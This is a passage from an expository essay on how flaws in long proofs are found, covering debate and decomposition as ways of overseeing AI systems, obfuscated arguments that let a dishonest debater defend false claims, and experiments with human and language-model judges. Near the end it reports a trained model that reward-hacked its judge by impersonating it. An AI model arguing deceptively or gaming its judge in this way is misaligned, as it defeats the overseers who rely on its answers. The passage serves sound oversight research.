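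The estimate will be too low if both readers find the same flaws easy. Suppose a paper has ten easy flaws, which each reader finds 80 per cent of the time, and ten hard ones, which each finds 10 per cent of the time. On average each reader finds 9 flaws, with 6.5 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 12.5, although there are 20. The readers will think they have missed about one flaw between them when they have missed eight or nine. Flaws that neither reader can detect don't affect the estimate.

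When readers specialise, the estimate errs in the other direction. A logician and a physicist might each find every flaw in their own half of a paper. Their lists of flaws would not overlap, so the formula would divide by zero even though they had missed nothing.

Small counts make the method unreliable even when its assumptions hold. If the readers in the first example had found 3 flaws in common instead of 4, the estimated total would rise from 12 to 16, and the number unseen from 2 to 5. For a proof with one fatal error, there is almost nothing to count. Wu and Vidick both found the error in Chen's ninth step, which suggests that the right specialists could see it but gives no information about errors that neither could see.

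The readers must also record their objections before they see each other's, because someone who has read a comment thread is likely to repeat what is in it. Public discussion of a proof makes it impossible to tell which errors each reader would have found alone, though it may help them find flaws that they would all have missed on their own. An organiser could get both benefits by collecting separate reports before opening the discussion.

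### Why a long proof can feel certain

Mathematicians are often almost certain of theorems with very long proofs, even though readers miss flaws. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) offers a model of how this confidence arises. It treats a proof as a network that links each claim to the claims it relies on and the claims that rely on it. A simulated reader believes or disbelieves each claim and keeps revising that belief based on its beliefs about the linked claims.

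If the reader thinks each step has a probability ε of being wrong, each neighbouring claim they believe multiplies the odds in favour of a claim by (1 − ε)/ε, and each one they disbelieve divides the odds by the same factor. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the factor is 99, so two believed neighbours turn even odds into about 9,800 to 1. Premises support a conclusion, and a conclusion that looks right also supports its premises, which philosophers call abduction.

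Doubt accumulates with each step along a single chain of claims. But many paths often connect the claims in a real proof, and the number of paths can grow as fast as the doubt along each one. Once the error rate is low enough, confidence can spread abruptly through the whole network of claims.

Viteri and DeDeo ran the model on 48 proofs written in the proof assistant Coq and on networks from four human texts, including Wiles's 1995 proof. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the average belief in the final theorem was above 0.98 for nearly all the Coq proofs and 0.941 for Wiles's network of 142 claims. If those 142 claims formed a simple chain, the chance that every step was sound would be about 24 per cent.

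The model may describe how mathematicians come to feel certain, but it does not show that their certainty is justified. One reason is that the simulated reader starts with a 75 per cent inclination to believe each claim, and the network amplifies that inclination. Viteri and DeDeo note that disbelief can spread just as easily, so a reader inclined to reject the claims could become nearly certain that the same theorem is false.

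The model also treats a theorem's premises as separate pieces of evidence, but a proof usually needs all of them. Independent arguments for the same result do provide separate evidence. A 20-step argument with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step fails about 18 per cent of the time, while two such arguments both fail only about 3 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. Citing the same lemma in ten places does not provide ten independent checks of it.

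The proves-too-much test also applies here. One of the four human texts was Spinoza's *Ethics*, a seventeenth-century work that derives claims about God, nature and the mind in the style of Euclid. The model assigns it a belief of 0.906, almost as high as for Wiles's proof. Few philosophers would be that confident in its conclusions just because of how its propositions cite one another. The model uses only the pattern of citations, so it would assign the same belief to a faulty proof with the same pattern.

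Viteri and DeDeo say that they are describing mathematical practice, not its justification, and that a proof with an error might produce the same jump in confidence. They suggest that fatal errors may leave a recognisable pattern in the network, but testing this would require a collection of invalid proofs.

Abduction can still provide good evidence for a theorem. People had good reason to believe the four-colour theorem after colouring many maps, but this gave them no reason to trust Kempe's proof of it. In the model, relying too much on abduction can even reduce overall confidence, because belief in the premises then depends almost entirely on belief in the conclusion.

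The networks also contain modules, which are groups of claims with many links to each other and few to the rest. A reader can come to believe one module without first settling the others, which suits readers who are expert in only part of the argument. There can still be structural flaws in the connections between modules.

### From half a page to a hundred pages

Experimenters can plant only errors they already know about, so their studies contain no flaws that are invisible to everyone. The studies therefore cannot measure how common such flaws are, and the 30 per cent in the table is an assumption.

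The experiments also make the relevant passage easy to find. Most of Weber's mathematicians judged the four elementary arguments in under ten minutes. In a 100-page paper, a reader has to reach the faulty page with enough time and attention left to question it. Suppose each of eight readers studies only a quarter of the paper and finds a flaw there half the time. If each picks a quarter at random, the group finds a given flaw about 66 per cent of the time. If an editor assigns two readers to each quarter, this rises to 75 per cent. If all eight choose the most interesting quarter, they will almost certainly find a flaw there but miss any flaw elsewhere, so their average detection rate across the four quarters falls to about 25 per cent.

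Even the editor's arrangement works only for flaws that lie within one quarter. A reader comparing neighbouring lines will not notice that a term has changed meaning since page 20, and the studies could hardly test for this because their proofs were short. Readers of a long proof may also have to trust hundreds of pages of earlier work, whereas the mathematicians in these studies needed only undergraduate knowledge for most of the arguments.

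In other ways, the readers in these experiments had a harder task than real checkers do. A specialist who cares about a result can return to it for months, try the method on another problem, or consult a colleague. Katz could also question Wiles, but these readers had no author to ask.

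## The theory of checking by debate and decomposition

When an argument is too long to read in full, somebody has to choose which parts to check. In debate, opponents who want to win make that choice, and theorists have worked out how much a weak judge can learn this way. The first results were very favourable, but the theorists assumed that an honest debater can always find a flaw if there is one.

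### How a debate narrows to one claim

Irving and colleagues explain the method using the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes below 16. There are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and Bob's task is to show that she is wrong.

1. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. She says 4 from 0 to 7 and 3 from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the 3.
2. She splits the 3 into 1 from 8 to 11 and 2 from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the 2.
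3. She splits the 2 into 1 for the pair 12 and 13, and 1 for the pair 14 and 15. Bob disputes the last pair.
4. She says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15, the judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

Alice's subtotals must add up to her earlier figure, so a false total forces her to give a false subtotal in every round. If she had given the true total, 6, Bob would have had only true figures to dispute. The judge only has to add small numbers and, at the end, check whether a single number is prime. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the number of primes below a million takes about 20 rounds.

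### What an ideal debate can decide

To work out which questions this method can settle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, the same limit that defines P. H takes a question q and the debaters' statements as input and outputs yes or no. In the table, ∃x means that Alice can find a statement x that makes H output yes, and ∀y means that H outputs yes whatever statement y Bob makes.

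| Who speaks | Condition for a yes | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) | P |
| Alice once | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Both, for polynomially many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include counting the primes below 2ⁿ and finding perfect play in a board game of limited length. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE question can be written in the form shown in the last row. Alice chooses the statements marked ∃ and Bob chooses those marked ∀, so if both play their best, Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes.

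Barnes and Christiano write in *Debate update* that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class in which even a written solution can be exponentially long. Under this rule, Bob may question a copy of Alice saved when she made a statement, so the copy doesn't know which part of the argument he later disputed. In the invented proof about square numbers, Alice could therefore no longer change the meaning of "prime factors" to suit the line under attack. Either the copy's answer would make one of the lines false, or Bob could show the judge two conflicting answers. The same rule lets Alice defend a solution too long to write down. Bob asks separate copies about single entries, and their answers will reliably agree only if they all describe the same solution.

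Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge may need to read very little. In their protocol, Alice writes down every intermediate result of a computation, and Bob names one that does not follow from its two inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and 3 more to check it. They prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, can decide every problem in PSPACE and slightly more.

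All these theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The theorems limit the judge's work, but not the work Bob must do to find the right step to dispute.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can exploit a real opponent's limits by making an obfuscated argument, one with a faulty step that neither side can find. Their example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes.

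A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. One test uses the fact that if p is an odd prime, then 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. Dividing 2¹⁴, which is 16,384, by 15 leaves remainder 4, and this shows that 15 is not prime without using its factors, 3 and 5. More reliable tests work on a similar principle.

Alice can nevertheless claim that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number X and says that there is no factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that she is wrong somewhere, but reliably telling which statement to dispute would let him find the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he guesses, she splits the range he chose and makes the same claim about each part. A search for factors can stop at the square root of the number, about 2¹⁰²⁴, so after roughly 1,024 halvings the dispute reaches a single candidate. That candidate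 almost certainly does not divide RSA-2048, so Alice wins.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general method for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that both debaters think is equally likely to be true or false. She asserts "A" and "if A, then F", exactly one of which is false. She then supports each assertion in the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, and exactly one is false.

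If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is flawed, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw. A judge who initially thought the argument 50 per cent likely to have such a flaw should still think it 49 per cent likely after 50 clean checks. Finding the flaw half the time would take 500 checks. Random checking works much better if the conclusion can be wrong only when many steps are wrong. With 10 flaws, 50 checks find at least one about 40 per cent of the time, and with 100 flaws they do so more than 99 per cent of the time.

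If the judge rules against anyone who fails to name the flaw, debaters are rewarded for obfuscation. But ruling against every long argument that might contain an unseen flaw would reject sound proofs too, because a dishonest Bob can always claim that there is an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano do not expect the RSA-2048 example itself to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding a factor is far harder than checking the proof of a primality test. But they could see no similar clue in the obfuscated arguments that people made about physics questions in their experiments.

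Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may toss coins and occasionally be wrong. For a question in MA, Alice can write an argument of polynomial length that the judge can check without an opponent. A checker can go through all of an argument that short, but if it is much longer, Bob may not know where to look. They offer this as an analogy for people and language models, not a theorem about them. They think it matters in practice because experts can be justifiably confident about many things that they could not prove to a layperson step by step. They also expect the problem to limit oversight by decomposition, where it takes the form of a question broken into subquestions that the model cannot answer.

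### Why rewriting the argument does not help

The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") shows that any solution a computer can check in polynomial time can be rewritten so that a single flaw shows up almost everywhere. A reader who looks at only three randomly chosen bits of the rewritten version then has a fixed chance of catching a false solution. Repeating the test brings that chance as close to certainty as the reader likes.

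Many of these encodings use polynomials to spread the flaw, which in an ordinary proof stays in one line. Suppose that a proof consists of 1,000 numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree 999 or less takes those values at the points 1 to 1,000. The author gives the reader its values at 100,000 points, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at 999 points at most, so changing one of the original numbers changes about 99 per cent of the encoded ones. The encoding also turns rules such as "this line follows from those two" into equations between polynomials. If one line breaks a rule, an equation fails at nearly every point, and a reader who picks a point at random will probably see the failure. Other spot checks test whether the values come from a polynomial of low degree.

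The method works only if the rule for judging a step is a formula. For example, the formula x × y gives the right result for "x and y" when x and y are 0 or 1, and it also has a value when x is 2 and y is 5. The encoding depends on those extra values. A person's judgment can't supply them, because nobody can say how convincing a step is when its premise has a truth value of 5. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that the PCP theorem is false for computations that may consult a "black box" such as human judgment.

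Somebody could first translate the argument into a formal language, but they would have to decide what every vague term means, and a mistake in those decisions would carry over into the formal version. A program such as Lean's kernel can then check every step, so spot-checking saves only computing time.

### Writing out the whole argument

In 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided obfuscation by removing the narrowing. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge, and Bob names one he thinks is wrong. He can find it by going through every step and predicting how a person would judge it. If finding the answer takes T steps of computation, the honest debater needs only about T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

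A proof with a single fatal error poses no special difficulty for this method. Its disadvantage is the amount of writing it requires. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI system that writes software, which would have to explain how and why every piece of its code works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The method therefore remains subject to the limit that Barnes and Christiano described, and does not help an expert whose confidence comes from experience or whose argument would be impossibly long if spelled out for a layperson.

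### Letting the opponent be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduces prover-estimator debate, in which Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. This protocol keeps the narrowing but does not require Bob to know where the flaw is.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the current claim into a few subclaims. Bob says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
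3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until a person can judge the claim directly.

In each round, the protocol draws a set of true and false subclaims from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then hold. The result, z, is 1 if it would and 0 if not. The probability Bob gave that claim earlier is p, and a is Alice's prediction of whether p is too low (+1), too high (−1) or about right (0). Alice's reward is a × (z − p), multiplied by a stake that grows from round to round, and Bob loses whatever she gains. In the last round, a human verdict replaces z. Alice also gets a small reward at the start that depends on how well her answer matches Bob's first estimate.

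Suppose Alice says RSA-2048 is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges, each equally likely to contain one. Her ten subclaims are that each range contains no factor. Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false, and he gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90 per cent is too low. If a person could judge the ranges directly, she would be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1, but one time in ten she would be wrong and lose 0.9. On average she gains nothing, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

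The paper proves that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her from gaining by false answers, averaged over many questions. Bob's strategy needs more computing than Alice's, by a factor that grows like 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so Alice has to break claims into very few parts. The proof also does not give developers a way to find Bob's strategy, because it builds the strategy with a procedure that requires the right answers. In practice, developers would have to find it through training.

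An honest Alice now has a problem, because Bob can profess the same doubt about a sound argument. Suppose she has a correct proof with ten steps. Bob says that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is false, and that each step has a 90 per cent chance of being true. These claims are consistent. Although he is completely wrong about the conclusion, his probability for each step is off by only 0.1.

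The protocol therefore works well only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, even if the errors are correlated. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears if two of the eight are wrong. If Bob picks at random which two are wrong, each of the eight has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. ρ would still be 4 with 8,000 of 12,000 studies. In a proof with q steps that must all hold, one wrong step is enough to make the proof fail, so ρ is q.

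This determines how quickly the debaters can learn from training. With ten subclaims per round and three rounds, a debater who picks branches at random will find a single flaw in about one debate in 1,000. In prover-estimator debate the corresponding rate is about one in ρ³, or one in 64 if ρ is 4. For a proof, ρ is 10 and the rate is again one in 1,000, so the protocol is no better than random search.

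If Alice is honest but has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats this as a loss of usefulness, not safety, because the protocol returns no answer instead of a false one. It adds that the protocol would not be very useful if this happened with many important questions.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because its definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given others, rather than the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the version dated July 2026 lists them among its six authors. According to the acknowledgements, the proof assistant Lean rejected Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier proofs.

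### Barnes's objection

When *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol on a forum for alignment researchers, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it settled the problem she had raised. She read the definition of stability then in use as requiring that the error in a conclusion be no larger than the largest error in any subclaim, which would exclude every argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps. She had always seen the difficulty as telling sound arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can easily stay safe by ignoring everything that might be obfuscated. The corrected definition gives proofs a value of ρ, but the value is too high for them to gain anything, so her objection still stands.

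Irving agreed with her that the result should not greatly change people's view of the problem. He wanted more experiments with human debaters and datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments, and thought most later experiments had been too weak to detect them. He added that an honest argument must be compact as well as stable, and that Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims.

Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving about debate, questioned Barnes's assessment. He expected the result to change the minds of most people who had worried about obfuscation, unless they already knew that obfuscation threatened only the acceptance of sound arguments. He agreed that researchers should find out how often stable arguments exist, and he proposed a test in which debaters who can see a textbook proof argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, before a judge who cannot see the proof.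 The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in that case.

Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument is possible when there is enough independent evidence. If three independent pieces of evidence are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right 97 per cent of the time, while all three are right only 73 per cent of the time. But a judge must also be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. A mathematician usually has one proof, with steps that depend on each other. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests using Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for less precise ones.

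### Checking one AI system without an opponent

Debate theorists generally assume that one of the two AI systems argues for the truth and is about as capable as the other. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, drop this assumption for robust questions, whose answers stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the human judgments behind them are wrong. A single AI system gives an answer and the judgments it says people would make. If the answer is false, more than a fraction ε of those judgments must be false too, so people can catch the system by judging a random sample themselves. With ε at 1 per cent, checking 300 judgments would expose a false answer about 95 per cent of the time, whether the answer depends on 10,000 judgments or ten million. The steps that combine the judgments are an explicit computation, which the checker can verify by methods related to the PCP theorem.

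Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that no such method works for all computations. If one wrong judgment can change the answer, the checker has to test them all. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, since people make mistakes, and an answer that a few mistakes could reverse does not mean much. They suggest achieving robustness by asking several people the same question and taking the majority view. But that does not make a proof robust. If five people judge each of 1,000 steps, three wrong judgments about a false step, out of 5,000 judgments in total, are still enough to let it through.

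*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) reduces the work of checking by resetting the AI system between questions, which is impossible with a human author. The checker saves the system's state, asks a question, restores the state and asks another, so no answer can depend on the other questions. Cross-examination uses saved copies for the same purpose. In a test where an image classifier stood in for the human judge, the checker consulted the classifier about 76 times, while the largest computation consulted it 67 million times. The chance of accepting a false answer was only 2⁻⁴⁰, but so few random samples could achieve that only if a false answer needed roughly 30 per cent of the judgments to be wrong. The guarantee also fails if the system can store information somewhere that the checker does not reset.

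### How people knew where to look

Mathematicians usually found flaws by using concepts to decide where to look, rather than by descending through the argument at random. Immerman knew what his own theorem guaranteed, so he could go straight to the sentences in which Deolalikar assumed more. The referee who opened a 70-page paper at page 37 was looking for the place where the author had to overcome a known difficulty. Chen's 2024 paper on learning with errors identified the condition in step 9 as crucial, which gave readers a reason to test it.

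Barnes draws the same distinction. Debaters who understand a primality test can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma about it is right, so they would know which branch of a faulty proof to attack. Nobody has a comparable way to tell which range contains a factor of RSA-2048. Prover-estimator debate cannot distinguish these two situations. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can, because a judge could then trust even long, unstable proofs.

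Readers can sometimes use a concept to tell that an argument is flawed without finding the flaw. Those who tested Blum's paper on Tardos's function were in the same position as a debater who knows from a primality test that a number is composite but doesn't know its factors. Under the original rules of debate, they would have had to pick one branch of the argument to challenge, and would probably have lost. Mathematicians rejected the proof anyway, because it is the author's job to defend it. Prover-estimator debate is closer to this custom, since Bob, the estimator, can win just by expressing well-founded doubt. Authors do not always accept such a verdict, though. Voevodsky, for example, resisted Simpson's refutation for a long time.

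Structural flaws are a different problem because each part of the argument can be true by itself. Deolalikar used "parameter" in two senses, so an opponent with unlimited computing power could trace the dispute through either half of his draft and end at a true statement. Cross-examination would expose the double meaning, but prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination or counterarguments. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists restoring them as an open problem.

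Narrowing a dispute to one claim also helps only if the judge can decide whether that claim is true. The dispute over Mochizuki's papers narrowed to Corollary 3.12, which most number theorists could not judge.

Irving says that the guarantees of prover-estimator debate hold only if Bob knows what Alice knows, because otherwise she could hide a flaw that only she can see. He suggests using the same model, or similar ones, for both. But two copies of one model are likely to miss the same flaws, while the readers of Deolalikar's draft found its flaws partly because they knew different things.

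## Experiments with debate and divided work

Irving and others knew early on that a real debater might be unable to find a flaw. When Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics, they found that this happens easily.

### Physics debates between people

In 2019 and 2020 a team at OpenAI tested debate with questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but confuse most people. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two people who understood the right answer debated each question, one defending that answer honestly and the other defending a worse one by any means available. A judge who knew less physics then had up to ten minutes to read the debate and choose. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time.

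Suitable judges were hard to find. Online workers rushed or paid too little attention, so the team screened for people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong. But the early, free-form debates still failed with careful judges, even when they spent about an hour on one.

Dishonest debaters evaded questions by pretending not to understand them or by replying with new ones. In response, the team required each debater to set out separate claims. The opponent objected to particular claims, and the next round dealt with a single disputed claim. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

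This structure helped debaters who used true claims to suggest a false conclusion. An honest opponent had to pick one claim to dispute, but each was true. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round about which answer the claims supported together, and the honest debater could dispute that instead. Some debaters also kept the argument from progressing by returning to the same question whenever it was their turn to choose. After that, debaters had to give up a small part of their score to pursue a claim, and the debate ended when neither would do so.

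Ambiguity was harder to deal with. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice does take up more room below the surface, but the air no longer takes up any, so the total stays the same. The debater could defend the first half of the argument by using "the iceberg" to mean only the ice, and the second half by using it to mean the ice and the air together.

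The team responded with cross-examination. The opponent questions a saved copy of the debater, which does not know which part of the argument is under attack. Here, the opponent asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If it does, the claim that the iceberg displaces more water is false, and if it doesn't, the conclusion that the water overflows does not follow. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what the debaters quote from it.

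Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team devised two substitutes to use with human debaters. In one, if an answer surprises the opponent, the debaters replay the debate from the round where the term first appeared. In the other, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answers the question. Both give debaters a reason to write down their definitions early, which Deolalikar had not done.

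None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments, and the team could apparently construct one for every physics question it studied. Honest arguments looked much like obfuscated ones to a judge. One honest argument had around 30 claims before the debaters had expanded half of it. The largest disagreement about any single claim was whether it was certain or 96 per cent likely, and a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

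Barnes once played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was fairly sure that the dishonest argument was wrong, and she could argue that its conclusion would allow perpetual motion, but she could not find the bad step. The rules gave no credit for showing that an argument proved too much.

### Ten minutes each

Ought, a non-profit research group, studied divided work without an opponent. It tested factored cognition, the idea that people can do complex thinking by splitting it into subtasks that others can solve without knowing the whole task. In the relay experiment, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*, each programmer worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes and then handed the notes and code to someone new. Ought (2018) strictly enforced the time limit but let participants divide the work as they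 liked.

Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. Each problem would have taken one person working alone 20 to 90 minutes. The volunteers put in 48 hours in total, averaging about seven turns per problem, so many of the chains were probably too short to succeed however well people cooperated.

The long chains are more informative. One took 41 players almost seven hours and failed at least partly because of a bug in one line of code, which set the entry for a number's first digit to false when it should have been true. Every player could see the line, but recognising the mistake required understanding both the problem and the program, which was difficult in ten minutes. If all the readers reach only the same level of understanding, 41 of them may find little more than one would.

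One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes for whoever came next. The reasons for earlier decisions were easily lost between players, and each newcomer had to reconstruct them.

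Goldhaber, who led the project, later said it had not been very informative about factored cognition, because he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame. He and Evans called the work exploratory and said only that Ought had decided not to continue it for now.

### One step each

Ought's next experiments (2020) came closer to refereeing. They tested whether people could judge an argument if each of them saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the subclaims. Each judge estimated how likely one claim was to be true, given only the evidence directly below it. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

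The final analysis covered 49 arguments with about four steps each, and at least four people judged every step. With the most favourable settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69 per cent of the time. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. With another reasonable choice of settings, it was right 59 per cent of the time. Rejecting every claim unread would have been right 51 per cent of the time. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing even the false claims.

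Ought examined nine false claims that judges had wrongly accepted. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims covered the film's politics, the ban, and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert knew this but could not say so, because the rules allowed only quotations and no single quotation showed that evidence was missing.

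Judges also made the opposite mistake and rejected true claims. A reviewer might show that a film was good through two paragraphs of description without saying so, and short quotations did not convey that impression.

Ought planned to test deeper arguments, longer texts and rebuttals in the expert's own words. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought, had earlier written that its experiments were small and mostly involved people who knew the research, and that it needed larger ones. Instead, Ought moved on to building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. When somebody later asked whether anyone was still studying factored cognition outside Elicit, Ought replied "not sure". The work seems to have ended without a clear result.

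### Hidden texts and hard reasoning

Language models made it possible to run many more trials. In 2021 Wu and colleagues used a model to summarise novels piece by piece, and found that its summaries matched the quality of human ones for about 5 per cent of books. Most later debate experiments used reading comprehension. The debaters had read a story of several thousand words, and a judge who had not read it chose between two answers to a question about it.

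The first results were negative. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) reported an experiment in which human judges had limited time with the text and could read arguments and counter-arguments. The counter-arguments did not make them more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) reported better results with skilled human debaters. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

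In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy with debate, compared with 60 per cent without it, and model judges reached 76 per cent, compared with 48. *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* describes the "blind" condition used in such comparisons, in which a model answers without access to the story.

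These judges could have answered the questions if they had read the story. The experiments test whether two opponents can pick out the right passages for someone who hasn't read the text, and a quotation can often settle the question. A mathematician checking a proof already has the text. Deolalikar's readers had all 102 pages of his draft, but quoting a line from it did not show whether that line followed from the one before. The experiments relevant to proof checking show the judge everything but use reasoning the judge cannot follow.

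In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024), debate beat unaided judging when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge and debaters saw the same problem. Hidden-text experiments remain relevant to an overseer who has no time to read the files an AI system used, but their accuracy figures are a poor guide to how accurately judges would assess long proofs.

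The usual comparison with consultancy may also make debate look better than it is. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out that a judge who hears both sides should obviously do better than one who hears only one side, which is wrong half the time. They propose to measure how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth than by lying. If a judge would give a truthful system's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying system's answer 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. In a small test with 100 school arithmetic problems, where the debaters could have a calculator and the judge could not, debate scored highest. Consultancy scored lower than leaving the judge alone, and longer debates did not help.

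### Critics and judges in 2026

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used harder problems in code, logic and mathematics. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged it. The judge was 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject. In the other three, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions.

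The judges often seemed to follow the critic without checking. In one pair of models, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must be due to question difficulty, since critics get the harder questions wrong. But the weakest judges summarised the arguments instead of testing them, and made basic arithmetic mistakes when they did try to check. Rebuttals added almost nothing to the critic's first statement.

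Julian Michael, who had run the 2023 experiment, objected that this was not really debate, because the critic could agree with the proposer, and thought it was closer to a grader with extra help. Elasky and colleagues replied that they intended to train models under both cooperative and adversarial rules. Their results are still relevant to proof checking, where a critic who can say "I found nothing wrong" is closer to a referee than to an opponent who has to object.

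Irving and colleagues had proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, not just to question ones already trained. Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges much more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success, on questions about long texts, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) then studied reasoning that the judge could see but might not understand, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems while a weaker Gemini model judged its solutions. They used the correct answers only to measure progress.

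Without a critic, the model learned to get high scores from the judge instead of solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking. Less than a third of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or an opponent in about 90 per cent of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

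Kenton and colleagues then had the same model also act as a critic, which gained whatever reward the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 per cent |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7 per cent |
| Correct answers instead of a judge | 77.3 per cent |

The two-point gain closes about 45 per cent of the gap between the first and third rows. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. When nobody knows the correct answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they cannot stop training in time.

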